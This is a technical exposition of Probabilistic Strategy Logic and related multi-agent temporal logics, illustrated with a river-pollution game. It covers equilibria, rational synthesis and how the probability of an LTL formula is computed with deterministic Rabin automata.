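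For memoryless strategies, P_β(ψ) is simply a probability in the finite induced Markov chain. If both companies toss a fair coin in every state, then P[x₁, x₂](¬low U (high ∧ X high)) is 5/13 at normal, as calculated earlier. The question of whether the first company can secure this goal with probability one half becomes

∃x₁ ∀x₂. P[x₁, x₂](¬low U (high ∧ X high)) ≥ 0.5.

Arithmetic terms can express statements that do not fit PATL's pattern, such as "high water is at least twice as likely as low water at the next step", written P[x₁, x₂](X high) ≥ 2 × P[x₁, x₂](X low). In the normal state, this requires high water to have a probability of at least 2/3. The companies can achieve this together, but neither can guarantee it alone. Formulas can also compare the probabilities that different strategies produce, so they can define a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent gains by changing only its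 own strategy.

### Division by zero

Inverses make it possible to write conditional probabilities. From normal water, the chance that the river stays high for a second step, given that it is high after the first, is

P[x₁, x₂](X (high ∧ X high)) × P[x₁, x₂](X high)⁻¹.

If the first company always treats and the second always discharges, the expression equals 0.375/0.5 = 0.75. If both always discharge, the river cannot be high after one step, so the expression requires the inverse of 0.

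In PSL, a comparison is false if either side contains the inverse of a term whose value is 0. With two dischargers, it is therefore false that the conditional probability is at least 0.7, and also false that it is at most 0.7. Because of this convention, it is safer to define τ₁ > τ₂ as (τ₂ ≤ τ₁) ∧ ¬(τ₁ ≤ τ₂), which is false when either side is undefined. The usual definition, ¬(τ₁ ≤ τ₂), is true in that case.

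### Translating PATL into PSL

The PATL operator becomes a row of quantifiers. Let β give each agent i its own variable xᵢ. Then ⟨⟨C⟩⟩≥c ψ has the same meaning as

(∃xᵢ for each i in C) (∀xⱼ for each j outside C) P_β(ψ) ≥ c,

and the other bounds work in the same way. For X high at normal, the four coalitions give these sentences:

| Coalition | PSL sentence | Truth at normal |
|---|---|---|
| neither company | ∀x₁ ∀x₂. P[x₁, x₂](X high) ≥ 0.5 | false |
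| first company only | ∃x₁ ∀x₂. P[x₁, x₂](X high) ≥ 0.5 | true |
| second company only | ∃x₂ ∀x₁. P[x₁, x₂](X high) ≥ 0.5 | true |
| both companies | ∃x₁ ∃x₂. P[x₁, x₂](X high) ≥ 0.5 | true |

If ψ contains further coalition operators, the same translation applies to them, with new variables for each operator. The translation also covers PATL*, since PSL path formulas include all of LTL.

A PATL or PATL* formula matches its PSL translation exactly if both logics let the agents use the same strategies. Belardinelli and colleagues restrict the coalition to memoryless strategies but allow its opponents unlimited memory, whereas the memoryless version of PSL restricts all agents to memoryless strategies. This makes no difference for PATL, because the opponents' MDP always has an optimal memoryless strategy for promoting or preventing a single "next" or "until" goal. The opponents may do better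 with memory against a longer PATL* goal, so a guarantee can fail under Belardinelli and colleagues' definition even though its translation is true in memoryless PSL.

PSL can also alternate quantifiers more often than a single PATL operator, which allows only one switch from "there is" to "for all". With three agents, ∃x₁ ∀x₂ ∃x₃ lets the third agent adapt to both of the others. *Dependences in Strategy Logic* (2017) points out that, in the standard semantics of Strategy Logic, a later strategy's action after a given history may depend on what the earlier strategy would do after quite different histories, including ones that never occur. Likewise, ∀x₁ ∃x₂ in PSL lets the second company tailor its strategy to the whole of the first company's rule. This is appropriate if the first company publishes its policy, but it assumes too much knowledge if the second company could learn about its rival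 only by watching the river.

### Strategies inside a temporal goal

Nesting in PSL can express either what an agent *could* do later or what its current strategy *will* do. Suppose that both companies treat normal water and discharge into high water, so that a river starting at normal alternates between the two. Let x₁ and x₂ stand for these strategies, and consider two formulas:

A: ∃y₁ ∀y₂. P[y₁, y₂](X high) ≥ 0.75

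B: P[x₁, x₂](X high) ≥ 0.75

In high water, A is true because the first company could keep the river high with probability 0.75 by switching to treating. B is false because the river is certain to drop under the current strategies. From normal water, P[x₁, x₂](X A) is therefore 1 and P[x₁, x₂](X B) is 0.

When strategies are memoryless, one can evaluate such formulas from the inside out. A gets a truth value in each state and is then treated as an atomic proposition in the LTL formula around it. B contains the outer variables x₁ and x₂, so its truth value in a state can change with the strategies assigned to them. One can therefore treat B as an atomic proposition only after fixing those strategies.

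### Carrying the history or shifting the strategy

When strategies have memory, evaluating a nested formula in the middle of a run requires information about the past. For example, the company described earlier discharges for ever once the river has been high twice in a row. If its neighbour always discharges, then after the history normal, high, high, the probability of high water at the next step is 0. If the evaluation restarted at high water without this history, the company would treat and the probability would be 0.75.

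Standard Strategy Logic avoids the error by shifting strategies forward. After a history ρ, it replaces a strategy f by a new strategy f_ρ, which acts as f would if ρ had already happened. *A Decidable Fragment of Strategy Logic* (2012) gives the definition

f_ρ(last(ρ) · ρ′) = f(ρ · ρ′),

where ρ′ is whatever follows ρ. In *Reasoning About Strategies* (2011), this update applies to all the assigned strategies at once, and *Exact Complexity of the Satisfiability Problem for Strategy Logic* (2026) still uses the same convention. For a strategy with finitely many modes, shifting is simple. Gerlach and colleagues keep the same machine and change its starting mode to the one that it has reached. In the example, the shifted strategy is the earlier three-mode machine started in mode B.

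PSL instead keeps the strategy unchanged and keeps track of the full history. It applies f directly to the history normal, high, high, so a variable stands for the same function throughout the formula. Aminof and colleagues took this approach from work on Strategy Logic with imperfect information. Both methods give 0 in the example because f_ρ prescribes the same actions after the shortened history as f does after the full one.

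It matters which strategies the shift covers. In *On the semantics of Strategy Logic*, Bouyer, Gardy and Markey (2016) studied a variant that shifts only the strategies players are using. A strategy stored in a variable then starts from the beginning when a player takes it up later, which would give 0.75 in the example. This variant fits the idea of assigning the same strategy at different times, but they proved that it makes the model-checking problem undecidable, so no algorithm can solve every case.

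All these conventions agree for memoryless strategies. The histories ρ · ρ′ and last(ρ) · ρ′ end in the same state, so f_ρ = f.

### The vanilla fragment

Aminof and colleagues also define a smaller logic, vanilla PSL, in which every temporal operator stands directly under a probability operator. History formulas and arithmetic terms are as before, but path formulas can take only three forms:

ψ ::= φ | X φ | φ U φ.

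Here φ must be a history formula, so any further temporal operator inside it needs its own P. "Always" can still be expressed, because the probability of G φ is 1 minus the probability of F ¬φ. R can be expressed in the same way, so PATL translates into vanilla PSL, while PATL* in general needs the larger logic.

The goal ¬low U (high ∧ X high) isn't vanilla, because X stands inside U with no probability operator of its own. Adding one, for example by replacing X high with P[x₁, x₂](X high) ≥ 0.75, would change the meaning. If the first company always treats and the second always discharges, a run that begins normal, high, normal, low satisfies the new goal at its second state, because the next state was likely to be high. The run fails the original goal, which requires a high state to actually be followed by another.

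Some longer goals do have a vanilla equivalent. The statement that high water returns infinitely often with probability 1, P[x₁, x₂](G F high) = 1, has F directly under G. It is equivalent to

P[x₁, x₂](F ¬(P[x₁, x₂](F high) = 1)) = 0,

which means that the river has no chance of reaching a point from which a return to high water is less than certain. Aminof and colleagues note that one can also add G F φ to the list of permitted path formulas without raising their bound on the cost of model checking.

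## Which game-theoretic properties can be expressed?

To state that a company has no reason to change its strategy, a formula has to compare two probabilities: the company's chance of reaching its goal now and its chance after the change. A constant such as 0.5 can't stand in for either of them, because both depend on the strategies in use. PSL allows the comparison directly. If the first company's goal is ψ, switching from x₁ to y brings no gain when

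P[y, x₂](ψ) ≤ P[x₁, x₂](ψ).

If formulas could compare probabilities only with constants, they would need a separate condition for every rational number c, stating that if the left side is at least c, so is the right side. No formula can include all these conditions, because there are infinitely many of them and a formula is finite. If the system and the strategies are deterministic, every probability is 0 or 1, so the condition for c = 1 is enough. This is why ordinary Strategy Logic can define equilibria in deterministic systems, as *Probabilistic Strategy Logic* notes.

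### Payoffs, best responses and equilibria

An agent may care about several goals to different degrees. Suppose that agent i receives a reward cᵢⱼ, possibly negative, whenever a run satisfies the goal ψⱼ. Its expected payoff is then a weighted sum of probabilities, which is an ordinary arithmetic term of PSL:

Eᵢ[x₁, x₂] = cᵢ₁ × P[x₁, x₂](ψ₁) + … + cᵢₖ × P[x₁, x₂](ψₖ).

For example, suppose that the river is normal, that each company values high water at the next step at 3, and that treating costs it 2. PSL goals refer to states and not to actions, so the model needs extra states that record who has just treated. With a proposition treated₁ for this purpose, the first company's payoff is

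E₁[x₁, x₂] = 3 × P[x₁, x₂](X high) − 2 × P[x₁, x₂](X treated₁).

If the companies treat normal water with probabilities x and y, the first company's payoff is 3(x + y)/2 − 2x = 1.5y − 0.5x, and the second company's is 1.5x − 0.5y.

A strategy is a best response if no other strategy would give the agent a higher payoff while everyone else's strategy stays the same:

BR₁(x₁, x₂) = ∀y. E₁[y, x₂] ≤ E₁[x₁, x₂].

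In a Nash equilibrium, every agent plays a best response. For two agents the formula is

NE(x₁, x₂) = BR₁(x₁, x₂) ∧ BR₂(x₁, x₂),

and each further agent adds one more condition. Treating always lowers a company's own payoff here, so the only equilibrium in normal water is for both companies to discharge. Each then gets 0, although each would get 1 if both treated.

Adding a constant ε to the right-hand side of each best-response inequality gives an ε-equilibrium, in which no agent can gain more than ε by switching strategies. Joint treatment is a 0.5-equilibrium, because a company that stops treating raises its payoff from 1 to 1.5.

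The formula NE(x₁, x₂) expresses that a given strategy profile is a Nash equilibrium. *Verifying Equilibria in Finite-Horizon Probabilistic Concurrent Game Systems* (2025) studies the problem of deciding whether this holds when the input includes a finite-state machine for each agent's strategy. The formula ∃x₁ ∃x₂. NE(x₁, x₂) expresses that the game has at least one equilibrium. In memoryless PSL, the deviation variable y also ranges only over memoryless strategies, so the formula does not cover deviations that use memory.

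### The matching game

Two agents each choose heads or tails, once and simultaneously. Agent 1 wants the choices to match and agent 2 wants them to differ. The model has a starting state and four final states, one for each joint action, and the proposition *match* is true in two of the final states. The agents' payoffs are the probabilities of X match and X ¬match, so the existence of an equilibrium is the sentence

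∃x₁ ∃x₂. (∀y. P[y, x₂](X match) ≤ P[x₁, x₂](X match)) ∧ (∀y. P[x₁, y](X ¬match) ≤ P[x₁, x₂](X ¬match)).

Let p and q be the probabilities with which agents 1 and 2 choose heads. The choices match with probability

m = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

Agent 1's best reply to q is to always choose agent 2's likelier side, which produces a match with probability max(q, 1 − q). Agent 2's best reply to p is to always choose the side that agent 1 is less likely to pick, so that the choices differ with probability max(p, 1 − p). Compared with their present payoffs, m and 1 − m, the agents could therefore gain

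max(q, 1 − q) − m and max(p, 1 − p) − (1 − m).

Neither gain can be negative, and their sum is max(p, 1 − p) + max(q, 1 − q) − 1. Each maximum is at least 1/2, and both equal 1/2 only when p = q = 1/2, so this is the only case in which both gains are zero. The game therefore has exactly one equilibrium, in which both agents randomise evenly and each succeeds with probability 1/2.

If strategies must be deterministic, the sentence is false. Under every deterministic profile, one agent is certain to fail but could make itself certain to succeed by switching its choice, so no such profile is an ε-equilibrium for any ε below 1. If agent 1 chooses heads with probability 0.6 and agent 2 tosses a fair coin, always choosing tails would raise agent 2's probability of success by only 0.1.

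A single formula can also mix deterministic and randomised strategies. *Probabilistic Strategy Logic* describes an extension with variables for deterministic strategies, so a formula can require a deterministic equilibrium that withstands randomised deviations. *Natural Strategic Ability in Stochastic Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) similarly adds a quantifier for "natural" strategies of a given complexity k, where complexity is the length of a strategy's description.

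### Choosing among equilibria

A game can have several equilibria with different payoffs, and *The Complexity of Nash Equilibria in Simple Stochastic Multiplayer Games* (2009) observes that one may want an equilibrium whose payoffs meet certain requirements. In PSL, these requirements can be added to the equilibrium formula as extra conditions, as in NE(x₁, x₂) ∧ E₁[x₁, x₂] ≥ 0.4.

To pick out an equilibrium with the highest total payoff, the formula compares it with every other equilibrium:

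NE(x₁, x₂) ∧ ∀z₁ ∀z₂. (NE(z₁, z₂) → E₁[z₁, z₂] + E₂[z₁, z₂] ≤ E₁[x₁, x₂] + E₂[x₁, x₂]).

*Automatic Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Systems* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues, 2020) describes a stag-hunt game between one player and a coalition of two. The game has three equilibria, two with payoffs of 2 and 4 and one with payoffs of 6 and 9. Only the last, in which everyone cooperates, satisfies the formula. The formula compares only equilibria, so the profile that satisfies it may not have the highest total payoff overall. In the river with treatment costs, joint treatment has the highest total, 2, but isn't an equilibrium, so joint discharge satisfies the formula with a total of 0.

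An equilibrium may also rely on behaviour that would make no sense if the agents ever had to carry it out. Suppose that both companies want high water infinitely often and ignore the cost of treatment. They treat normal and high water but discharge into low water. From normal water they reach their goal with probability 1, so this is an equilibrium. But if the river did become low, it would stay low for ever, and either company could restore it by treating. A subgame-perfect equilibrium rules this out by requiring an equilibrium after every history. PSL can express it by placing NE inside a temporal goal:

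∀z₁ ∀z₂. P[z₁, z₂](G NE(x₁, x₂)) = 1.

The strategies z₁ and z₂ can bring the river to any reachable state, and x₁ and x₂ must form an equilibrium from every point along the way.

The list in *Probabilistic Strategy Logic* also includes Pareto optimality, dominated strategies and k-resilience, which requires that no group of up to k agents can benefit by deviating together. Joint discharge isn't 2-resilient, because both companies gain if they start treating together.

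### Independence and rational synthesis

PSL can multiply probabilities, so it can state that two events are independent under a given profile:

P[x₁, x₂](ψ₁ ∧ ψ₂) = P[x₁, x₂](ψ₁) × P[x₁, x₂](ψ₂).

In the matching game, let ψ₁ be "agent 1 chooses heads" and ψ₂ be "the choices match". The left side is pq and the right side is pm. They are equal if q = 1/2, in which case learning agent 1's choice reveals nothing about who has won. They are also equal if p is 0 or 1, because agent 1's choice is then known in advance.

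Rational synthesis is the problem of designing one agent, the "system", to work well among others that pursue their own goals. Requiring success against every possible behaviour is often too strict, since some behaviour would hurt the agents that chose it. The formula therefore considers only responses in which all the other agents play best responses:

∃x₁ ∀x₂ … ∀xₙ. (BR₂ ∧ … ∧ BRₙ) → P[x₁, …, xₙ](ψ) = 1.

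Only agents 2 to n have to be in equilibrium. *Non-cooperative rational synthesis problem for probabilistic strategies* (2024) calls this a "0-fixed Nash equilibrium" because the system, player 0 in that paper, commits to its strategy before the others choose.

In the river example, the first company is the system and its goal is X high from normal water. Against an arbitrary neighbour, the company can guarantee a probability of only 0.5. If the neighbour also wants high water and has no treatment costs, its only best response is to treat, and the formula is true. With the treatment costs given earlier, the neighbour discharges and the formula is false.

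If the system's strategy leaves the other agents with no equilibrium, the condition before the arrow is never met, so the formula is true whether or not ψ holds. A designer can prevent this by also requiring that at least one equilibrium exists. Replacing the universal quantifiers with existential ones, and the arrow with "and", gives a weaker variant in which ψ has to hold in only one equilibrium.

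### Stochastic Game Logic: automata as goals

*Stochastic Game Logic* (Baier, Brázdil and colleagues, 2012) had already introduced a logic in which a chosen strategy stays in force for the rest of the formula unless a nested operator replaces it. The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩‖B‖⟨⟨C⟩⟩Φ means that A has a strategy such that, for every strategy of B, C has a strategy that makes Φ true. In one example, a banker follows a plan that earns 100,000 dollars within a year with probability 0.9, but must always be able to switch to another plan that makes 120,000 dollars available the next day.

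Goals in Stochastic Game Logic (SGL) are deterministic Rabin automata, finite machines that read a run step by step and accept it according to which of their states they visit infinitely often. They can express more than LTL can. For example, no LTL formula can express that the water is high at every even-numbered step and unrestricted in between, but a small automaton can check this by alternating between two states. Automata are harder to read than LTL formulas, though, because even "next" and "until" each need their own automaton.

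SGL compares probabilities only with constants, so it can't in general express the PSL formulas above. It can still describe an equilibrium whose payoffs are known in advance. An SGL formula can state that some strategy profile achieves goal ψ₁ with probability exactly c₁ and goal ψ₂ with probability exactly c₂, and that neither agent can exceed its own constant by switching strategies.

Baier and colleagues define SGL for turn-based games, in which only one agent moves in each state. The matching game doesn't fit this model, because whoever moved second would see the other's choice and win. SGL also makes weaker assumptions than memoryless PSL about agents to which the formula assigns no strategy. These agents may use unlimited memory even when the others must be memoryless, because Baier and colleagues regard them as unpredictable intruders.

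### rPATL: accumulated rewards

Many engineering requirements concern quantities that build up over a run, such as time, fuel or money. The logic rPATL adds expected rewards to PATL. *Model Checking and Strategy Synthesis for Stochastic Games* (Kwiatkowska, 2016) describes a version for turn-based games in which a formula can refer to a total reward, a long-run average, or a ratio of two rewards, such as fuel per unit of time. A formula can also require a coalition to meet several targets with one strategy.

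Kwiatkowska and colleagues extended rPATL to simultaneous moves, with rewards that accumulate over a fixed number of steps or until the system reaches a goal. For example, a reward of 1 per step measures the time until the river is next high. Starting from normal water, the first company can keep the expected time down to 6 steps by always treating, even if its neighbour always discharges. PSL can express the total reward over a fixed number of steps, as a sum of probabilities for each step, but it has no term for the total over an unbounded number of steps.

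For equilibria, rPATL has a dedicated operator. The formula

⟨⟨C:C′⟩⟩max≥x (P[ψ₁] + P[ψ₂])

states that coalitions C and C′, which together contain all the agents, have a subgame-perfect equilibrium that maximises their total payoff, and that this total is at least x. A second version uses "min" for costs. When a goal has no time limit, the definition asks only for an ε-equilibrium, because it is an open problem whether exact ones always exist.

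In one of the paper's examples, two users share a radio channel, and each has enough energy for one transmission. If both transmit at once, each succeeds with probability q. When each user only wants its message to get through, one user waits for the other in the best equilibria, and both succeed with probability 1. When each wants to be among the first to get through, both transmit immediately, and each succeeds with probability q.

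The operator covers fewer cases than the PSL formulas. It handles only two coalitions, and a formula can bound their total payoff but not each coalition's payoff. For goals without a time limit, the checking algorithm also assumes that every profile settles the outcome with probability 1. The goal F high on the river violates this assumption, because the outcome is never settled if two companies always discharge into low water. *Multi-Agent Verification and Control with Probabilistic Model Checking* (2023) describes later extensions to equilibria that use a shared random signal and equilibria that minimise the difference between the players' payoffs. PSL needs no new operator for the second, since a formula can compare the squares of the differences. However, rPATL has working software, PRISM-games.

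### HyperSt²: several plays at once

HyperSt², the logic that Gerlach and colleagues introduced, is a "hyperlogic", meaning that its formulas can relate several separate executions of a system. A formula first names the starting state of each play and then assigns strategies, which different plays may share. To express a Nash equilibrium, it starts two plays from the same state and gives both the same joint strategy. If agent 1 alone then changes its strategy in the second play, its probability of reaching its own goal must be no higher there than in the first, and likewise for agent 2. (The printed formula compares agent 1's goal in the first play with agent 2's goal in the second, which appears to be a slip.)

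PSL can make the same comparison, because each of its probability terms can have its own binding. But a PSL term concerns only one play, while a HyperSt² probability can concern several together, such as the chance that two independent plays are ever in a target state at the same time. HyperSt² is limited to turn-based games, and extending it to rewards and simultaneous moves is left to future work.

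Gerlach and colleagues prove that HyperSt² can express every PATL formula without time bounds. It can also express the rPATL equilibrium operator for probabilities if the goals have no time bounds and contain no further strategy quantifiers. For turn-based games without chance, it can also express Hyper Strategy Logic if no two agents share a strategy variable. It can't express all of PATL* because it doesn't allow one temporal operator directly inside another.

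It is an open question whether HyperSt² can express equilibria nested inside other strategy operators. A nested equilibrium seems to require new plays that begin partway through a run, but HyperSt² introduces all its plays at the start of the formula. HyperSt² is also conjectured to be unable to express all of SGL, even when SGL's goals use only LTL-style operators. Inside a nested formula, SGL restarts a strategy that has memory, whereas HyperSt² shifts it forward.

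The difficulty of checking a HyperSt² formula depends on the strategies allowed:

| Strategies | Model checking for HyperSt² |
|---|---|
| unlimited memory, randomised | undecidable |
| at most k memory modes, randomised | decidable |
| memoryless and deterministic | PSPACE-hard and in EXPTIME |
| memoryless and deterministic, with a fixed number of plays | PSPACE-complete |

PSPACE contains the problems solvable with polynomial memory, and EXPTIME those solvable in exponential time. A problem is hard for a class if it is at least as difficult as every problem in the class, and complete if it also belongs to the class. For the third row, the algorithm tries every starting state and every strategy, and calculates the probabilities by solving linear equations. With n plays of a game that has |S| states, it may need |S|ⁿ equations, so five plays of a ten-state game can require 100,000. If n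 is fixed, this number grows only polynomially with the size of the game. Gerlach and colleagues leave open whether the problem in the third row is in PSPACE or is EXPTIME-hard.

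## How is the probability of satisfying an LTL formula computed?

If both companies toss a fair coin in every state, a river that starts normal satisfies ¬low U (high ∧ X high) with probability 5/13. The earlier calculation added up a geometric series, which worked because the successful runs have a simple pattern. The general algorithm needs no such pattern. It takes any finite Markov chain with known transition probabilities and any LTL formula, and it has five steps:

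1. Translate the formula into a deterministic Rabin automaton, which accepts exactly the runs that satisfy the formula.
2. Combine the chain and the automaton into a larger Markov chain, the product chain.
3. Find the bottom components of the product chain. These are sets of states that are all reachable from one another and that the chain can never leave.
4. Mark the bottom components that meet the automaton's acceptance condition.
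5. Solve linear equations for the probability of reaching a marked component.

### The automaton

An automaton reads one letter at each step and moves to its next state. Each letter is the set of atomic propositions true in the chain's current state, so the river produces the letters {low}, {high} and, in normal water, the empty set. In a deterministic automaton, the automaton's current state and the letter determine a single next state. Each run of the river therefore produces exactly one run of the automaton.

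An infinite run has no last state, so acceptance has to depend on which states recur. *Probabilistic Model Checking via Families of Deterministic and Unambiguous Finite Automata* (Baier, Klüppelholz and Spork, 2026) gives the standard definition of Rabin acceptance. A Rabin automaton has one or more pairs (T, R) of sets of states, and it accepts a run if, for at least one pair, the run visits T only finitely often and R infinitely often. Some papers write the two sets in the opposite order.

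For the goal ¬low U (high ∧ X high), four automaton states are enough:

| Automaton state | Meaning | On low | On normal | On high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| waiting | undecided, last letter not high | failed | waiting | one high |
| one high | undecided, last letter high | failed | waiting | done |
| done | two highs in a row came before any low | done | done | done |
| failed | low came first | failed | failed | failed |

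The automaton starts in "waiting" and has one Rabin pair, with T empty and R = {done}. If the river alternates forever between normal and high water, the automaton moves back and forth between "waiting" and "one high" and never visits "done", so it correctly rejects the run.

The set T matters for other goals. For example, suppose an automaton has two states, H after reading high and N after reading anything else. With T empty and R = {H}, it accepts the runs that satisfy G F high. With T = {N} and R = {H}, it accepts those that satisfy F G high, because the water must eventually stay high. Büchi automata are simpler and have only a set of states to visit infinitely often. No deterministic Büchi automaton can express F G high, so the method uses Rabin pairs.

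### The product chain

A state of the product chain is a pair (v, q) of a chain state and an automaton state. The product moves from (v, q) to (w, q′) with probability p(v, w) if the automaton goes from q to q′ on reading the label of w, and with probability 0 otherwise. Each w has exactly one matching q′, so every row still sums to 1. The automaton only records what has happened and does not affect the water.

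The automaton has already read the label of the first state when the product starts, so a normal river starts in (normal, waiting). With coin-tossing companies, the product is:

| Product state | Next product state |
|---|---|
| (normal, waiting) | (high, one high) 0.5, (low, failed) 0.5 |
| (high, one high) | (high, done) 0.625, (normal, waiting) 0.375 |
| (high, done) | (high, done) 0.625, (normal, done) 0.375 |
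| (normal, done) | (high, done) 0.5, (low, done) 0.5 |
| (low, done) | (low, done) 0.625, (normal, done) 0.375 |
| (high, failed) | (high, failed) 0.625, (normal, failed) 0.375 |
| (normal, failed) | (high, failed) 0.5, (low, failed) 0.5 |
| (low, failed) | (low, failed) 0.625, (normal, failed) 0.375 |

Three river states and four automaton states give twelve pairs, but the process can reach only these eight. It can't reach (low, waiting), for example, because reading low always takes the automaton out of "waiting".

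Fischer (2025), in *Runtime Verification for LTL in Stochastic Systems*, uses a different product, in which the automaton reads a state's label when the chain leaves that state. Both versions give the right probability, but mixing them causes an error. A product that starts with the automaton in its initial state and reads labels only on arrival skips the first label. A river that starts low would then get a probability of 0.375 × 5/13, or about 0.144, of achieving the goal, although it has already failed.

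If the strategies have finite memory, the chain's states already contain the agents' memory modes. The automaton state is then one more component.

### Why every run ends in a bottom component

The river's product has two bottom components, one formed by the three "done" states and the other by the three "failed" states. A run of any finite chain enters a bottom component with probability 1 and then visits all of that component's states infinitely often.

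Every state has a path to a bottom component. The chain divides into strongly connected components, which are maximal sets of mutually reachable states. A path can't return to a component it has left, and there are finitely many components, so a path that keeps leaving components whenever it can must eventually reach one with no way out, which is a bottom component.

If the chain has N states, the path needs fewer than N steps. Let ε > 0 be the smallest probability among these paths, taking one path for each state. From any state, the run has probability at least ε of entering a bottom component within the next N steps. The probability that it is still outside after kN steps is therefore at most (1 − ε)ᵏ, which tends to 0 as k grows.

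For the second part, suppose that the run has entered a bottom component B, and let t be any state of B. Every state of B has a path to t, so the same argument shows that the run visits t with probability 1. The argument also applies from any later step, so for each m, the probability that the run never visits t after step m is 0. A countable union of events of probability 0 also has probability 0, so the run visits t infinitely often with probability 1. Since B is finite, the run visits every state of B infinitely often with probability 1.

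So the automaton states that recur forever are exactly those that appear in B, and B alone determines whether the automaton accepts. B is accepting if, for some Rabin pair, it contains no automaton state from T and at least one from R. Runs that enter B satisfy the formula with probability 1 if B is accepting and with probability 0 otherwise. The acceptance probability is therefore the probability of reaching an accepting bottom component.

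A rejecting component may contain runs that satisfy the formula. In one of Fischer's examples, the goal is F G P and one bottom component contains a state f, where P is true, and a state g, where P is false. A run that stays in f forever satisfies the goal. But the chain repeatedly has a chance to move to g, so such runs have probability 0.

The argument depends on the chain being finite. The history chain from the earlier section has no bottom components because it never returns to a state.

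Fischer applies the same result to a system whose transition probabilities are unknown. A monitor watches a single run and builds a chain from the transitions seen so far, using their observed frequencies as probabilities. When the run revisits a state, this chain has only one bottom component, because every observed state can reach the latest one along the run. The formula then has probability 0 or 1 in the observed chain, which gives the monitor its verdict. The monitor also computes a confidence score, using a known lower bound on the real chain's transition probabilities. Fischer proves that the verdict is eventually correct and that the confidence then grows without limit.

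### The linear equations

Let x_u be the acceptance probability from product state u. Then

x_u = 1 if u is in an accepting bottom component,

x_u = 0 if u is in a rejecting bottom component, and

x_u = Σ_w P(u, w) · x_w for every other u,

where P(u, w) is the product's probability of moving from u to w. The last equation averages over the next state: the run moves to w with probability P(u, w), and from there its acceptance probability is x_w.

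In the river's product, the "done" component is accepting and the "failed" component is rejecting. Only two unknowns remain, p_n for (normal, waiting) and p_h for (high, one high):

p_n = 0.5 · p_h + 0.5 · 0 = 0.5 · p_h

p_h = 0.625 · 1 + 0.375 · p_n = 0.625 + 0.375 · p_n.

Substituting the second equation into the first gives p_n = 0.3125 + 0.1875 · p_n, so p_n = 0.3125/0.8125 = 5/13, which agrees with the geometric series. The equations also give p_h = 10/13. This is the probability that a river that starts high satisfies the formula, because its first letter takes the automaton to "one high". For a river that starts low, the probability is 0.

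For G F high, the product with the two-state automaton has three reachable states, (low, N), (normal, N) and (high, H). The coin-tossing river can rise or fall between any two neighbouring levels, so all three states are reachable from one another and the product is a single bottom component. This component contains H, and T is empty, so G F high has probability 1 and there are no equations to solve. For F G high, T = {N} and the component contains N, so the probability is 0.

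These last two results depend only on the graph of possible transitions, so they would be the same if 0.625 were 0.9 or 0.1. However, changing a probability to 0 can change the graph. For example, if both companies always discharge, low water never improves, the only bottom component is (low, N), and the probability of G F high drops from 1 to 0.

### Spurious solutions

It might seem enough to set x_u = 1 in the accepting components and use the averaging equation everywhere else. But this can leave wrong solutions. Suppose that both companies always discharge and the goal is F high. Low water stays low with probability 1, so the averaging equation for its value v is

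v = v,

which is true for any v. Normal water always becomes low, so it has the same value. One solution assigns probability 1 to a goal that the river can never reach from either state.

The same problem appears in the coin-tossing example. The equations for the three "failed" states hold whenever all three have the same value c. If c isn't fixed, the solution for normal water is

p_n = 5/13 + (8/13) · c.

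Setting c = 1 would give p_n = 1, so the goal would appear certain. The correct value, c = 0, has to come from the analysis of the graph.

A backward search from the accepting bottom components finds every state that can reach one. All other states get the value 0, including those in the rejecting components. The search uses only the graph and takes time proportional to its size.

Once these values are fixed, the solution is unique. Let d be the difference between two solutions. It is 0 in every bottom component, so on the remaining states d = Qd, where Q contains the probabilities of moving among those states. Applying this repeatedly gives d = Qᵏd. Each row of Qᵏ sums to the probability that a run from that row's state is still outside every bottom component after k steps. This tends to 0 as k grows, so d = 0. In the river example, the probability that the goal is still undecided ten steps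 after starting in normal water is 0.1875⁵, or about 0.0002.

The correct solution is also the smallest non-negative one, a description that remains useful when the transition probabilities depend on unknown strategies.

### Why the automaton must be deterministic

A nondeterministic automaton may have several possible next states for the same letter, and it accepts a run of the chain if at least one sequence of choices is accepting. Such automata can be much smaller than deterministic ones, but the equations above can give the wrong answer for them.

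Suppose the goal is high water at step 1 or step 2, written X high ∨ X X high. A nondeterministic automaton can choose at the start which step to check. If the companies toss coins and the water starts at normal, the river is high at step 1 with probability 0.5 and at step 2 with probability 0.3125. Adding the probabilities for the two choices gives 0.8125.

The true probability is 0.5, because if the river isn't high at step 1, it is low and can't become high at step 2. The error comes from counting runs that begin normal, high, high twice, once for each choice. These runs have probability 0.3125. Adding a third choice, high water at step 3, makes the total about 1.195, which can't be a probability because it exceeds 1. The true probability for three steps is about 0.594.

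Treating the automaton's choices as decisions in an MDP avoids double counting, but it can give a probability that is too low. For example, the formula X X high ∨ X X ¬high is always true. An automaton for it could choose at the start whether to check for high or non-high water at step 2. The decision-maker would then have to predict the water level. The best prediction, "not high", is right with probability 0.6875, so the MDP would give this value instead of 1.

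For this second formula, adding the contributions gives the correct probability, 0.3125 + 0.6875 = 1. No run can be both high and not high at step 2, so the automaton never accepts the same run in two ways. Such automata are called unambiguous. Li, Paul and colleagues (2026) explain in *Word Automata with Limited Nondeterminism* that the accepting runs of an unambiguous automaton correspond to disjoint events, so no probability is counted twice.

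### Where the method comes from

In *Probabilistic Strategy Logic*, Aminof and colleagues base their probability calculation on work by Vardi (1985) and by Courcoubetis and Yannakakis (1995), which did not use Rabin automata. According to *From LTL and Limit-Deterministic Büchi Automata to Deterministic Parity Automata* (2017), Courcoubetis and Yannakakis built on Vardi's work and introduced automata that are only partly deterministic to decide whether a formula holds with probability 1. Later researchers mostly preferred fully deterministic Rabin automata because these also give the exact probability. They could obtain these automata with a construction that Safra published in 1988.

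Courcoubetis and Yannakakis also developed a method that doesn't use automata. It removes temporal operators from the formula one at a time and splits the states of the chain to record whether each removed part is true. In the coin-tossing river, X high is true in high water with probability 0.625, so high water splits into high⁺, which is always followed by high water, and high⁻, which never is. The goal becomes ¬low U high⁺, which no longer contains X.

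Normal water now moves to high⁺ with probability 0.5 × 0.625 = 0.3125, to high⁻ with probability 0.1875 and to low with probability 0.5. From high⁻ the river always returns to normal. The probability of the goal from normal water therefore satisfies p_n = 0.3125 + 0.1875 · p_n, which again gives 5/13.

### The cost of determinism

For a given deterministic automaton, the whole calculation takes time polynomial in the size of the chain and the automaton, but the automaton may be very large. Fischer states the standard bound that a formula of length n has a deterministic Rabin automaton with at most 2^(2^O(n)) states, which is doubly exponential in n.

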